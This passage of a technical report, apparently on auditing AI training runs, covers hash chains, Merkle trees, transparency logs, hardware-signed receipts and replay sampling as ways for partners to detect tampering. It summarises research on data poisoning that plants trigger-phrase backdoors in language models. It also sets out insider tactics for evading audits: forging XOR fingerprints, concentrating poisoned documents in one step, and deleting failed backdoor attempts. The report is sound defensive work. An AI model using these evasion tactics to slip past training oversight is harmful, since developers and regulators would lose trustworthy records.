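| Skipped updates, interventions, hardware errors | when they happen | departures from the plan |
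| Container digest, library hashes, flags, GPU layout | at the start and after any change | the program and its order of arithmetic |
| Digest of the full checkpoint | every checkpoint | data cursor, generator states and counters as well |

With separate digests for the weights and the optimizer state, an auditor can tell which of the two an insider altered. Liu and Sharma also keep them separate, and for the weights they use a special sketch, described in a later section. In their scheme, the trainer must hash each optimizer state twice, once as the output of an update and once as the input to the next, and log both digests. If somebody edits the state between the two updates, the digests disagree, so the edit can be detected without replaying anything.

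Other designs include less in each link. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) joins the previous digest to a hash of the update, the learning rate and metadata such as the step number and a commitment to the batch. Hashing just the update takes less compute when fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model.

When a cluster resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the next entry in the hash chain should link to the last step before the crash and record the checkpoint as its parent. This keeps the abandoned steps in the chain. If the entry linked to the checkpoint's step instead, an insider could stage a crash to erase the evidence in between.

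A toy hash function shows how a change spreads through the chain. It adds the entry to the previous link, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The chain starts at 50 and the first entry is 12, so the function computes 37 × (50 + 12) = 2,294, and the first link is the remainder, 72.

| Step | Entry | Link | Link if entry 2 changes from 45 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
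| 1 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 45 | 87 | 23 |
| 3 | 7 | 44 | 100 |
| 4 | 30 | 11 | 63 |

With this toy function, an insider could hide the edit by also changing the fourth entry from 30 to 75, which brings the last link back to 11. Nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

But an insider can recalculate every link from the edit onwards, whatever the hash function. The new chain is consistent, so only a copy of the old last link exposes the edit. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) reports a small test that chained ten updates of a classifier, added 0.01 to the weights at step 3 and recomputed the chain. All eight hashes from step 3 onwards changed. The paper concludes that a validator needs only the last link, which holds if the validator received that link before the edit and stored it where the insider can't write.

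### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs instead of in sequence. *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven entries.

1. Hash each entry separately. The seven results are the leaves: a, b, c, d, e, f and j.
2. Hash neighbouring leaves together. This gives g from a and b, h from c and d, and i from e and f. Leaf j has no partner and moves up unchanged.
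3. Hash g and h together to get k, and i and j to get l.
4. Hash k and l together to get the root.

The root commits the developer to all seven entries and their order. To give an inclusion proof, which shows that the fourth entry belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the entry and the hashes c, g and l. The auditor hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d into h, then g and h into k, and finally k and l into the root. If the result equals the root that the auditor already holds, the entry belongs to the tree. The specification also requires a byte with the value 1 in front of every pair before hashing, which stops anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry.

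Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one of Open-1B's 80,957 steps needs up to 17 hashes, because 80,957 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 544 bytes. Under the specification's rule for uneven trees, steps after the first 65,536 need at most 15 hashes.

All 80,957 step hashes take only 2.6 MB, so an auditor of Open-1B could download the whole list. Trees are more useful when the list is long or confidential. Open-1B's corpus contains 332 million documents, whose digests would fill 10.6 GB, but a proof that one document belongs to the corpus takes 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. A developer could use such a proof to show a regulator one document without handing over the others. The leaves would then need salts, because each proof also reveals the hash of the neighbouring leaf.

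*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes hashing the data, its order during training and the rest of the procedure into a Merkle tree, and signing the root. It argues that a trainer then can't give false information about the data, because training is deterministic once the leaves fix its inputs. On a large cluster, training is deterministic only if engineers also control the order of arithmetic.

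### What each structure proves cheaply

The table compares the two structures for Open-1B's step hashes.

| Task | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an edit anywhere in the record | compare the last link, 32 bytes | compare the root, 32 bytes |
| Add an entry | 1 hash | up to 18 hashes |
| Prove that step 40,000 belongs to the record | digests of the 40,957 later entries, 1.3 MB | 17 hashes, 544 bytes |
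| Prove that the record still contains last week's, unchanged | about 21,600 digests, 0.7 MB | at most 18 hashes, 576 bytes |

The tree also helps settle disputes efficiently. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor repeats the training, builds a second tree over the checkpoints and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down, move into the first half that disagrees and repeat until they reach the first disputed step. This takes about 17 rounds for 80,957 steps. A judge then needs to re-run only that step to see which party is right. An auditor therefore can't win merely by alleging fraud, and a trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit.

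The parties could also use binary search on a chain, since all its links differ after the first disagreement. However, the trainer could invent a link in the middle, and the auditor would have to rehash all the later entries to check it against the last link. In a tree, each pair of hashes must combine into the one above it, so the auditor can check each answer immediately.

The program can combine the two structures by adding an entry to the chain after every step, building a tree over the entries at every checkpoint, and putting the tree's root into the next entry.

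### Hashing weights spread over many GPUs

SHA-256 reads its input from beginning to end, which is slow for billions of numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that cuts each array into fixed-size chunks and hashes them in parallel on the GPUs. A CPU then joins the chunk digests in order and hashes the result. Swapping two chunks or altering any number changes the final digest.

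The way the program cuts the array also affects the digest. If two GPUs hold four weights each, the final digest covers two chunk digests. If four GPUs hold two each, it covers four and comes out different, even though the eight weights are the same. The record must therefore specify the order of the arrays, the number format, the chunk size and the order of the chunk digests. If chunk boundaries depend only on position in the array, the digest stays the same when the number of GPUs changes, as Open-1B's numbered data windows do.

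Open-1B's hash depends on how the model and data were divided among GPUs. Each of the eight GPUs in a machine holds a slice of the model, and Donaghy and colleagues have every GPU hash its own slice of the weights, optimizer state and gradient, along with its own batches. An auditor with one GPU therefore has to cut the model into the same eight slices before hashing.

### What step hashes cost

Donaghy and colleagues tested Open-1B on one to six machines with the same batch of 4.7 million tokens, and hashing its state took about 6 seconds per step in every case. Adding machines shortened the computation but not the hashing, because each GPU still had a slice of the same size to hash.

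| Machines | Time per step | Share spent on hashing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 s | 4.9% |
| 2 | 63 s | 9.3% |
| 4 | 36 s | 16.7% |
| 6 | 28 s | 21.4% |

Over 80,957 steps, hashing took about five and a half of the 27.8 days of computing. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that time would cost about $16,000, more than twice the estimated cost of storing all the checkpoints for two years.

Most of this may be avoidable. Gensyn's program hashes on the host machine, so it first has to copy the data out of the GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPUs instead and expect this to nearly eliminate the 6 seconds, but they haven't reported a test.

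A developer could also hash the weights, optimizer state and gradient less often. Together they come to about 20 GB, and hashing them only at every tenth step would have cut the share on six machines to less than 3%. A batch takes up only 19 MB, so hashing it at every step adds almost no overhead. An auditor could still check every segment, but could trace a mismatch only to a block of ten steps. A partner who altered a step and reversed the change within the same block would also be harder to catch, provided the state at the end of the block exactly matched that of an honest run.

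At frontier scale, the time spent hashing depends on how many copies of the model the cluster holds. The hypothetical run has about 14 TB of weights, averages and gradients on 20,000 GPUs, or 0.7 GB per GPU if each number is stored once. At Open-1B's speed, hashing that would take about 1.5 seconds of an 86-second step. With ten copies it would take about 15 seconds, unless the program hashed only one of them. These figures are extrapolations, since no public run of that size has hashed every step.

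### Fast fingerprints and a determined insider

Fault detectors avoid this overhead with simpler fingerprints. PyTorch's *torch.hash_tensor* converts every number in an array to 64 bits and combines them with XOR. The result doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so swapping two weights leaves it unchanged. Two equal numbers also cancel out.

Later designs close some of these gaps. *TrainSDC* (2026), a system for catching chip errors, computes two 64-bit XOR fingerprints for certain arrays in the model and compares them between two runs of the same calculation. The second fingerprint mixes each number with its position before combining it, so swapping two numbers would normally change it. Another PyTorch function, described in *Add torch.utils._content_store*, scrambles the data with random multipliers and produces a 160-bit hash. The developer needed to hash up to 80 GB at a time and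 estimated that a conventional cryptographic hash would take minutes.

An insider can still defeat such fingerprints. Suppose the insider has altered the weights and wants the 128-bit XOR fingerprint to match the honest one. They choose a few hundred other weights that hardly affect the model and pick two acceptable values for each. Switching a weight from one value to the other flips a known set of bits in the fingerprint, whatever the other weights are. The insider needs a combination of switches that flips exactly the bits that are wrong. Finding it means solving 128 equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1, which a computer can do almost instantly if the chosen weights can together affect all the bits. Mixing each weight's position into the fingerprint doesn't help, because the insider can calculate its effect.

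SHA-256 hashes are harder to forge than XOR fingerprints, because the effect of changing one number depends on all the others. A joint project can use XOR fingerprints to find faulty chips during the run, as ByteDance does with OpGuard, but the training record needs a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 or BLAKE3.

### A published training ledger

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete but small design for a training ledger, intended to let sellers of training data support their prices with records of how the data contributed to a model. The ledger starts with a Merkle root over the identifiers of the training documents and a salted digest of the initial weights. After each step or checkpoint, the program adds an entry with the step number, the batch's document identifiers, the validation scores and a digest of the new weights. A hash chain links the entries,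 and an auditor performs four checks.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the dataset root from the document identifiers | the list of identifiers is the committed one | whether the texts behind them changed, or training used others |
| Recompute the chain and compare the last link | nobody has edited an entry since the chain was made | whether the entries were true |
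| Compare the first and last weight digests with the claimed models | the ledger begins and ends at those models | how training got from one to the other |
| Compare the reported scores and valuations with the entries | the figures agree with each other | whether anyone measured them correctly |

A trainer who used five extra documents and left them out of the entries would pass all four checks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks establish the record's integrity but don't verify the training computation. An auditor couldn't verify it by replay either, because the entries contain no optimizer state, learning rate or random state.

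Two details of the program also weaken the binding. It rounds weights to eight decimal places before hashing them, so a change that disappears in rounding leaves the digest the same. If a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, the program duplicates the last one. A list of three documents therefore has the same root as the same list with its third document repeated at the end, and a seller could claim either. Recording the number of documents next to the root would fix this, as would the rule in the certificate specification, which never duplicates a node.

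A trainer could also write the ledger after the fact, because the design builds the chain in its final stage and Xu and colleagues leave publishing it with a timestamp to future work. Their experiments tested how well the system ranks data sources, using models with 256 input features and 12 training examples per subject area. Xu and colleagues report no attempt to tamper with the ledger and no measurement of its overhead.

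## Transparency logs and outside signatures

A partner who has kept an old digest can tell when somebody has edited the record, but may be unable to convince anyone else. Suppose partner B saved the digest for step 50,000 and it differs from the one in partner A's files. Each can accuse the other of altering the record, because whoever holds a private chain can rebuild all of it in seconds. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard, points out that signing each entry doesn't solve this, because every signature can still be valid after the holder has deleted entries, reordered them or written new ones later.

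An outside party can add the time to a digest and sign both, which shows that the digest existed by then. It can also give everybody the same list of digests, which stops an insider from presenting one history to partner B and another to an auditor. The partners can't easily do either alone. The outside party needs to see only the digests, not the record itself.

### Certificate Transparency

The model for such a service is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that establish a website's identity. A browser trusts a site because a company called a certificate authority has signed a statement that a certain key belongs to it. If an authority signs such a statement for the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification behind the seven-entry tree described earlier,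 explain how logs bring these certificates to light:

1. An authority submits a certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
2. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and regularly signs a tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root.
3. Anyone who holds a tree head can request an inclusion proof for a particular certificate.
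4. Anyone who holds two tree heads can request a consistency proof, which shows that the newer tree contains the whole of the older one, unchanged.
5. Monitors download every new entry, recompute the root and look for certificates that a site's owner never ordered.

A log can't stop an authority from signing a bad certificate, and nobody notices the mistake unless they look for it. The partners in a joint run would also have to check their log regularly. If the operator has tampered with the log, a failed check gives the auditor evidence that the operator can't deny, because the operator signed the contradictory statements.

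### A consistency proof worked by hand

A toy hash can combine two numbers x and y by taking the remainder when 5x + 3y is divided by 101. Suppose the seven leaves a, b, c, d, e, f and j are 12, 45, 7, 30, 21, 64 and 50.

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g, from a and b | 5 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 195 | 94 |
| h, from c and d | 5 × 7 + 3 × 30 = 125 | 24 |
| i, from e and f | 5 × 21 + 3 × 64 = 297 | 95 |
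| k, from g and h | 5 × 94 + 3 × 24 = 542 | 37 |
| l, from i and j | 5 × 95 + 3 × 50 = 625 | 19 |
| root, from k and l | 5 × 37 + 3 × 19 = 242 | 40 |

When the log held only three entries, its root combined g and c, which gives 491 and a remainder of 87. A partner who saved the root 87 last week and receives the root 40 today wants to know whether the first three entries have changed. The operator sends c = 7, d = 30, g = 94 and l = 19, and the partner uses them to compute both roots.

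- Old root: g and c give 87, which matches the saved value.
- New root: c and d give 24, g and 24 give 37, and 37 and l give 40, which matches today's value.

The same g and c went into both roots, so the first three entries are unchanged. If an insider had changed the second leaf from 45 to 46, g would now be 97 and today's root would be 14. If the insider sent the new g, the old root would come out as 1 instead of 87. If the insider sent the old g, the new root would come out as 40 instead of 14. A forger could find other numbers that pass both tests with the toy function, but doing so with SHA-256 isn't practical.

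### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the tree, each consistent with its own past, and show one to partner A and the other to partner B. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this "split view" and that users must therefore trust the operator. Users could expose it by comparing the tree heads they received, but the specification doesn't define how.

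Newer logs address the problem with witnesses, independent parties who co-sign tree heads. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new head only after checking its consistency with the heads it signed before. One honest witness is enough to show that the log only grows. To rule out a split view, a reader accepts a head only if at least N of M witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting heads would need N signatures each, so at least 2N − M witnesses would have to sign both. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, an attacker would need to corrupt at least five.

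Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated computers. A single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so trust in all 15 depends on that team's reputation. Witnesses also don't examine the entries, so they would co-sign a log full of false digests.

### Logs for AI models

Developers already use transparency logs for AI models, mainly to protect finished files. The Sigstore paper *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training program would sign a model using Sigstore's software-signing tools. The program proves its identity, or its developer's, to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log. The company can watch the log for models signed in its name, which should expose an insider who releases an unauthorized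 one.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the developer lists the hash of every file in a release, such as the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list, so that one signature covers all the files. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

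The signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them. Google (2025) adds the condition that the training infrastructure must be trustworthy and not compromised, which is what partners in a joint project doubt. If an insider tampered with the run at step 40,000, the developer would sign the altered model in good faith. Sharif notes in another draft internet standard that Sigstore signs model files at rest and doesn't cover where the training data came from.

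Model signing could be extended to training in progress. Sigstore's proposed integration with PyTorch would sign a model automatically whenever a program saves it, so it could log a digest of each checkpoint during the run. But Sigstore calls trusted records of the training workflow a future step, and Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among the details they still plan to add. The signed claims proposed by Tan and colleagues include a checksum of the training logs, but that checksum describes a run that has already ended.

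*SciCheck* comes closer with its published digest for every epoch, but only for very small models. No large run seems to have used a public log of this kind, although a developer could be keeping a private one.

### A design for a confidential joint run

Two partners can protect their record during training without publishing anything about the model.

1. After each step, the training program sends the step's entry, made up of digests, to a server at each partner. Neither partner's staff can write to the other's server.
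2. Once an hour, each server builds a Merkle tree from every entry it has received and checks that the new tree contains the previous one.
3. Each partner signs a tree head containing the run's name, the hour, the number of entries and the root.
4. The partners exchange signatures, then publish the SHA-256 digest of the head and both signatures.

Each partner has to compute the root from its own copy of the step hashes. If partner B signed whatever head partner A sent, B's signature would show only that B had received that head. When both compute the root, an insider who sends different entries to the two servers causes a mismatch within the hour. The specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets a co-signer attest to more than the log's consistency, so a partner's signature could also mean that it computed the root itself.

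Outsiders can't learn anything about the run from the published digest, because they can't guess the root that went into it. Including the hour makes the digest change even when training has stopped. In a dispute, either partner can produce the head and the signatures, and the outside log shows when the digest appeared.

The log can't prove that its entries are true. An insider who controls the training program could send the same false hash to both servers, and only a replay would expose it.

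The partners also need a rule for missing signatures, since otherwise either could halt the log by refusing to sign. They could publish the head with a single signature and record in the log why the other is missing. If a signature stayed missing for a day, training would pause until the partners had compared their copies.

### Who keeps the log

The partners can publish the digests in a public log, keep them in a log they share, or give them to a neutral body such as a notary or an auditor.

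| | Public log | Log shared by the members | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to collude to rewrite it | the operator, the members and enough witnesses | the members | the body and the members |
| What others learn | that somebody is publishing, and when | nothing | the body learns who the members are and when they publish |
| Main cost | watching the log | running a server at each member | agreeing on the body and paying it |
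| Main weakness | entries are permanent, even those published by mistake | an outsider must trust the members | the body can lose or withhold entries |

Storage is a negligible cost for all three. Publishing every hour during the hypothetical 100-day run would produce 2,400 digests, or 77 KB.

A public log can reveal the pace of training. If the partners published a digest after every 42 steps, an outsider could estimate the time per step from the gaps, spot breakdowns and notice when extra chips arrived. Publishing every hour, whether or not training is running, hides this. Certificate Transparency similarly requires an operator who receives no certificates during the merge delay to sign the old root again with a new timestamp. Outsiders could still see when the digests began and ended, so the partners might start publishing weeks before training and continue for weeks afterwards.

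An ordinary tree head includes the number of log entries, which would also reveal how many steps the run had completed, so the partners publish a digest of the head instead.

A public log can also expose the partners' identities. Sigstore's log stores certificates that tie each signature to a developer or a program. The signing format also accepts plain keys and private Sigstore instances, which avoid this exposure. Sigsum, another log design, stores as little metadata as possible.

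A log shared between the partners in a training run reveals nothing to outsiders. It is enough if each partner's only concern is tampering by the other's staff, since each holds the other's signatures. It would not convince a regulator, because the partners could agree to rewrite it together.

A neutral body would solve that problem, but rival states may struggle to agree on one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes finding an inspector that all the major powers would trust with their AI secrets as extremely difficult. A body that receives only digests needs much less trust. It can't read the record or forge the members' signatures, although it could lie about when a digest arrived. The partners can guard against this by sending the same digest to two bodies in different countries.

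### How often to publish

The partners can change entries until the digest covering them reaches the outside log. The table uses the hypothetical trillion-weight run, in which each step takes 86 seconds and costs $1,200 in computing.

| Interval | Publications in 100 days | Steps still open to change | Cost of re-running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 100,000 | 1 | $1,200 |
| One hour | 2,400 | 42 | $50,000 |
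| One day | 100 | 1,000 | $1.2 million |
| One week | 14 | 7,000 | $8.4 million |

Editing entries without repeating the training gains little, because the edited steps would fail a replay. Producing a rewritten stretch that replays correctly takes as much computing as the original. The bigger danger of a long interval between publications is that an insider has time to experiment. With a week between publications, the insider could poison some steps, test whether the backdoor works and, if it doesn't, go back to an earlier checkpoint and delete the failed attempt from the record. Publishing every hour leaves little time for this.

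Because the other partner keeps a live copy, an insider would already need access to both servers to delete the attempt. The interval therefore matters most when insiders at both partners work together, or when a regulator trusts neither partner.

Delays at the log give a bad entry more time to escape audit. Under Certificate Transparency, an operator can take the full merge delay to add an entry and may then hand out a tree head as old as the merge delay. Laurie and colleagues therefore put the maximum time for a bad certificate at twice the merge delay, or 48 hours for a one-day delay. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that users of newer logs check inclusion proofs instead of relying on signed timestamps, which avoids accepting an entry that the log doesn't yet contain.

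Witnessing is fast enough for almost any publication interval. In *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a discussion on Sigsum's mailing list, engineers consider how to have a busy log witnessed every 1 to 10 seconds. The partners could publish after every training step, but that would reveal the pace of training, so publishing hourly is a reasonable compromise. Before choosing a random segment to audit, they should wait for the next scheduled publication so that the digests covering that segment are already fixed.

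### Restarts and abandoned branches

The hash chain keeps the steps that a restart discards, so a step number may appear in the log more than once. Each entry therefore needs its own log position as well as a step number. The table shows the earlier example, in which the run crashed after step 12,345 and resumed from the checkpoint at step 12,300.

| Log position | Step | Branch | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
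| 12,345 | 12,345 | 1 | last step before the crash |
| 12,346 | none | 2 | restart from the step 12,300 checkpoint, with the reason |
| 12,347 | 12,301 | 2 | repeated step, same hash as position 12,301 |
| 12,391 | 12,345 | 2 | repeated step, same hash as position 12,345 |
| 12,392 | 12,346 | 2 | first new step |

If somebody deleted the 45 discarded entries, the next tree would fail its consistency check against the previous head. An auditor can also compare the number of step entries with the final step number. A log with 81,500 step entries for an 80,957-step run contains 543 repeated or discarded steps, and the restart entries should account for all of them.

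The log should treat deliberate changes of course the same way. For Marin's run, it would have kept both versions of the 32,000 steps the team retrained, along with the two optimizer experiments it abandoned. If an insider had trained several versions of a segment and kept the one where a backdoor worked, the log would show the unexplained attempts, although an honest team can also have many failed branches.

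Keeping this evidence takes little extra storage. To replay an abandoned branch, an auditor needs the checkpoint where it began, the entries for its steps and the data those steps used. The partners should therefore keep the checkpoint at the start of each branch, even if they delete nearby checkpoints.

When training ends, the partners should add a final entry naming the branch, step and weight digest of the released model. To close a Certificate Transparency log, the operator publishes a final tree head and can then destroy the signing key. Readers who know the final head can detect any entry added afterwards. The partners could close their log the same way and include its final head as a file in the model's signed release, which would link the model's signature to its training record.

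### Receipts signed by the hardware

All of these digests come from software that people on the cluster can alter. The chips could instead sign a record of their own work. In the FlexHEG proposal (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a tamper-proof enclosure holds each AI chip and a small auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor signs receipts that record what data the AI chip processed and how. According to Petrie and colleagues, a receipt could include hashes of the training data, and the guarantee processors could combine receipts from many chips into a single statement about the run.

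*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the proposal, describes a simpler version that follows Shavit's scheme of fingerprinting the chip's memory at random moments and stores the hashes securely in the hardware. The developer could keep the logs on site and hand them over only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or regulators could receive them after a delay. Either option avoids revealing the pace of a confidential training run in real time.

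A weaker form is possible with existing chips. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the software running in it. Petrie and Aarne describe a system from the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the processors sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs the data and code loaded later. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia didn't claim it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

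Hardware receipts reduce the need to trust the staff, but they require trust in the hardware instead.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can extract the signing key | someone with physical access attacks the chip | an enclosure that erases the key when somebody opens it |
| The guarantee processor has no backdoor | its designer or manufacturer adds one | open designs, scans of random chips, and processors from several makers that check each other |
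| The processor sees the real computation | an attacker feeds it false readings | placing it on the main data path and having it recompute a random share of the results |
| The list of genuine keys is correct | the manufacturer, who normally supplies the list, adds a false key | separate lists from each party that monitors manufacturing |

The full logs would be large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about 10 kernels a second and that describing each takes about a kilobyte. For the hypothetical run's 20,000 GPUs, that is 200 MB per second, or 1.7 PB over 100 days, about a third the size of an archive with a checkpoint every 200 steps. They conclude that on large clusters most checks would have to work from summaries spread across the devices.

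Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier training, counted from when a manufacturer starts work on them. Replacing the network card in each server with one that also acts as a guarantee processor would be quicker. The card already handles the traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory.

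Whether the partners would accept such receipts depends on who makes the chips. Two companies in the same country might both trust Nvidia's list of keys. A government that suspects the United States of tampering with American chips probably wouldn't trust it unless its own inspectors had monitored the factory. Partners training a model now would have to rely on co-signed digests, and could add hardware receipts to the same log once the technology is ready.

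## What a matching replay proves

Once the partners have co-signed a run's digests, an auditor can replay some of its steps and know that nobody has edited the record since. Suppose every replayed step matches. The partners would like to conclude that the released weights came from the process they agreed on. That follows only if five premises hold:

1. The record contains every input to every training step.
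2. The trainer committed to the record before knowing how the run would turn out or which steps the auditors would replay.
3. The auditors have good reason to trust the starting state.
4. The replayed steps match the record, and the record ends at the released weights.
5. The auditors replayed enough steps to make undetected tampering unlikely.

Even then, the conclusion concerns only where the weights came from. The agreed process may itself have been harmful.

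### Harmful data in an honest record

If an insider plants poisoned documents in the corpus before training begins, the record includes them and the replay still matches.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

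The researchers chose this crude backdoor because they could measure it during pre-training. Applying the result to subtler backdoors or much larger models is an extrapolation. Still, the partners could not find 250 bad documents among Open-1B's 332 million by reading them, so they would have to rely on automatic filters and on approving each source before the run.

Once somebody discovers a trigger, they can use the record to search the exact training data for it, find the documents and trace who supplied them. Donaghy and colleagues go further, claiming that an audit of Open-1B lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present, though it doesn't remove them. That seems too strong, since an auditor can know every document a model was trained on without knowing what it learned from them.

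### Code that both runs share

A bitwise match on a separate machine is good evidence that the record is complete for the replayed steps, because a missing file or setting would normally have changed the result. But a match doesn't reveal problems in anything the original run and the replay share. Suppose somebody tampered with a library before training so that it slightly alters the gradient whenever a certain phrase appears in a batch. If the auditor installs the same library from the recorded container image, both runs make the same alteration and the hashes match.

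The remedy is to replay with different code. The auditor can rebuild the libraries from source with another compiler, or use a second program that somebody else wrote to the same specification. Both programs must produce results that are identical bit for bit, so they must do the arithmetic in the same precise order. ByteDance's engineers achieved exact agreement between different training frameworks, so this is possible at least when one team controls both.

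Open-1B's audit program partly protects against compromised software because it runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 and ARM CPUs. These need different compiled code, so a compromised Nvidia compiler would probably cause a mismatch on a Mac. But every version comes from RepOps, which is proprietary, and a backdoor in its source code could produce the same altered results on all of them. An outsider could write a slow, simple version of each operation and compare its results with those from RepOps on batches from the actual run. Random test inputs would be less useful, because a careful attacker would make the backdoor act only under rare conditions.

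### When the auditors draw their sample

Publishing digests every hour leaves an insider little time to rewrite part of the run after seeing how it turned out. The insider must also be unable to predict what the auditors will choose to check. *SciCheck* falls short here because it makes a fixed number of draws, so a scientist who has seen the last one can cheat safely afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same small probability every time, so that early draws don't help anyone predict later ones. The number of checks then varies from run to run. With a 1% chance for each of Open-1B's 810 segments, auditors would check about eight on average, and none in roughly one run out of 3,400.

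### Training before the recorded start

If an insider trained a model on undeclared data, presented the result as the starting state, and recorded the rest of the run honestly, every later step would still match in a replay.

For a run that starts from random weights, the auditor can rule this out by generating the weights from the seed and comparing digests. An insider could then manipulate only the seed, and might try a million seeds and keep the most convenient. Two partners can prevent this if each commits to a random number, both then reveal their numbers, and the program derives the seed from the sum, so that neither partner can steer it.

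A run that starts from an existing model is harder to check. Liu and Sharma assume that the auditor has the full starting state and would notice if a trainer hid much in it. The second assumption is weak for a model with billions of trained weights, because testers rarely find a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. With only three such comparisons, they declined to draw a general rule.

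The partners can extend the record back to the run that produced the starting model. If no record of that run exists, they should conclude only that the released weights came from the starting model by the declared process. The same caution applies to any outside model that writes training text or grades answers, since a replay takes its output as given.

### Matches and mismatches

Matching segments are evidence about the released model only if they form an unbroken chain that ends with it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol, as described, would let a scientist commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Hashes are enough to close this gap. The state at the end of each segment must have the same digest as the state at the start of the next, and the last digest must match the released model's. If the developer rounds the weights to fewer bits before release,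 the record should also include the rounding program so that the auditor can repeat that step.

Forged records have passed checks that accept close results, so partners who suspect each other's staff of forgery should accept only a bitwise match.

For projects that can't achieve bitwise replay, *OVIG* offers a stricter tolerance check. It compares the gradients from the two runs instead of the final weights, and looks at how the differences are spread over all the weights instead of reducing them to one distance. Its tolerance limits come from honest replays on different GPUs. In its developers' tests, it caught every deviation they tried. But it assumes that most members of the auditing committee are honest, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, such as the altered running average described earlier.

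Tolerance checks also reject some honest work. *OVIG*'s false rejection rate stayed below 0.5% under fixed training settings and reached at most 1.1% when the developers varied the data, the GPUs and other conditions. If 1.1% applied to each interval separately, an auditor who checked 50 intervals of an honest run would reject at least one of them 42% of the time.

When replay is bitwise and the software is deterministic, an honest step fails to match only if a chip made an error. Such errors do happen and can go unnoticed, so although a match supports the declared process, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Partners who treated every mismatch as sabotage would eventually accuse an honest engineer. Retraining from the last matching checkpoint repairs the weights either way, so the cause matters mainly for deciding whether somebody should lose access to the cluster.

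### How many steps to replay

Replaying a whole run costs about as much as training it, so auditors usually take a sample. Suppose they replay a random 1% of the steps, and any altered step they replay fails. One altered step then escapes with probability 0.99. If an insider altered m steps, all of them escape with probability 0.99ᵐ, and the auditors find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99ᵐ

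To have a 99% chance of finding one, the auditors must replay a share f of the steps, where

f = 1 − 0.01^(1/m)

The last column of the table applies this share to the $120 million computing cost of the hypothetical trillion-weight run.

| Altered steps | Chance that a 1% sample finds one | Share to replay for a 99% chance | Cost of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | $119 million |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | $44 million |
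| 25 | 22% | 17% | $20 million |
| 100 | 63% | 4.5% | $5.4 million |
| 250 | 92% | 1.8% | $2.2 million |
| 459 | 99% | 1% | $1.2 million |

If an insider spread 250 undeclared documents across 250 steps, a 1% sample of steps would probably expose them. But the insider could put all 250 in a single step, which would cut the auditors' chance of catching them to 1%. At the average length Souly and colleagues used, the documents would fill only 9% of one Open-1B batch in the main phase.

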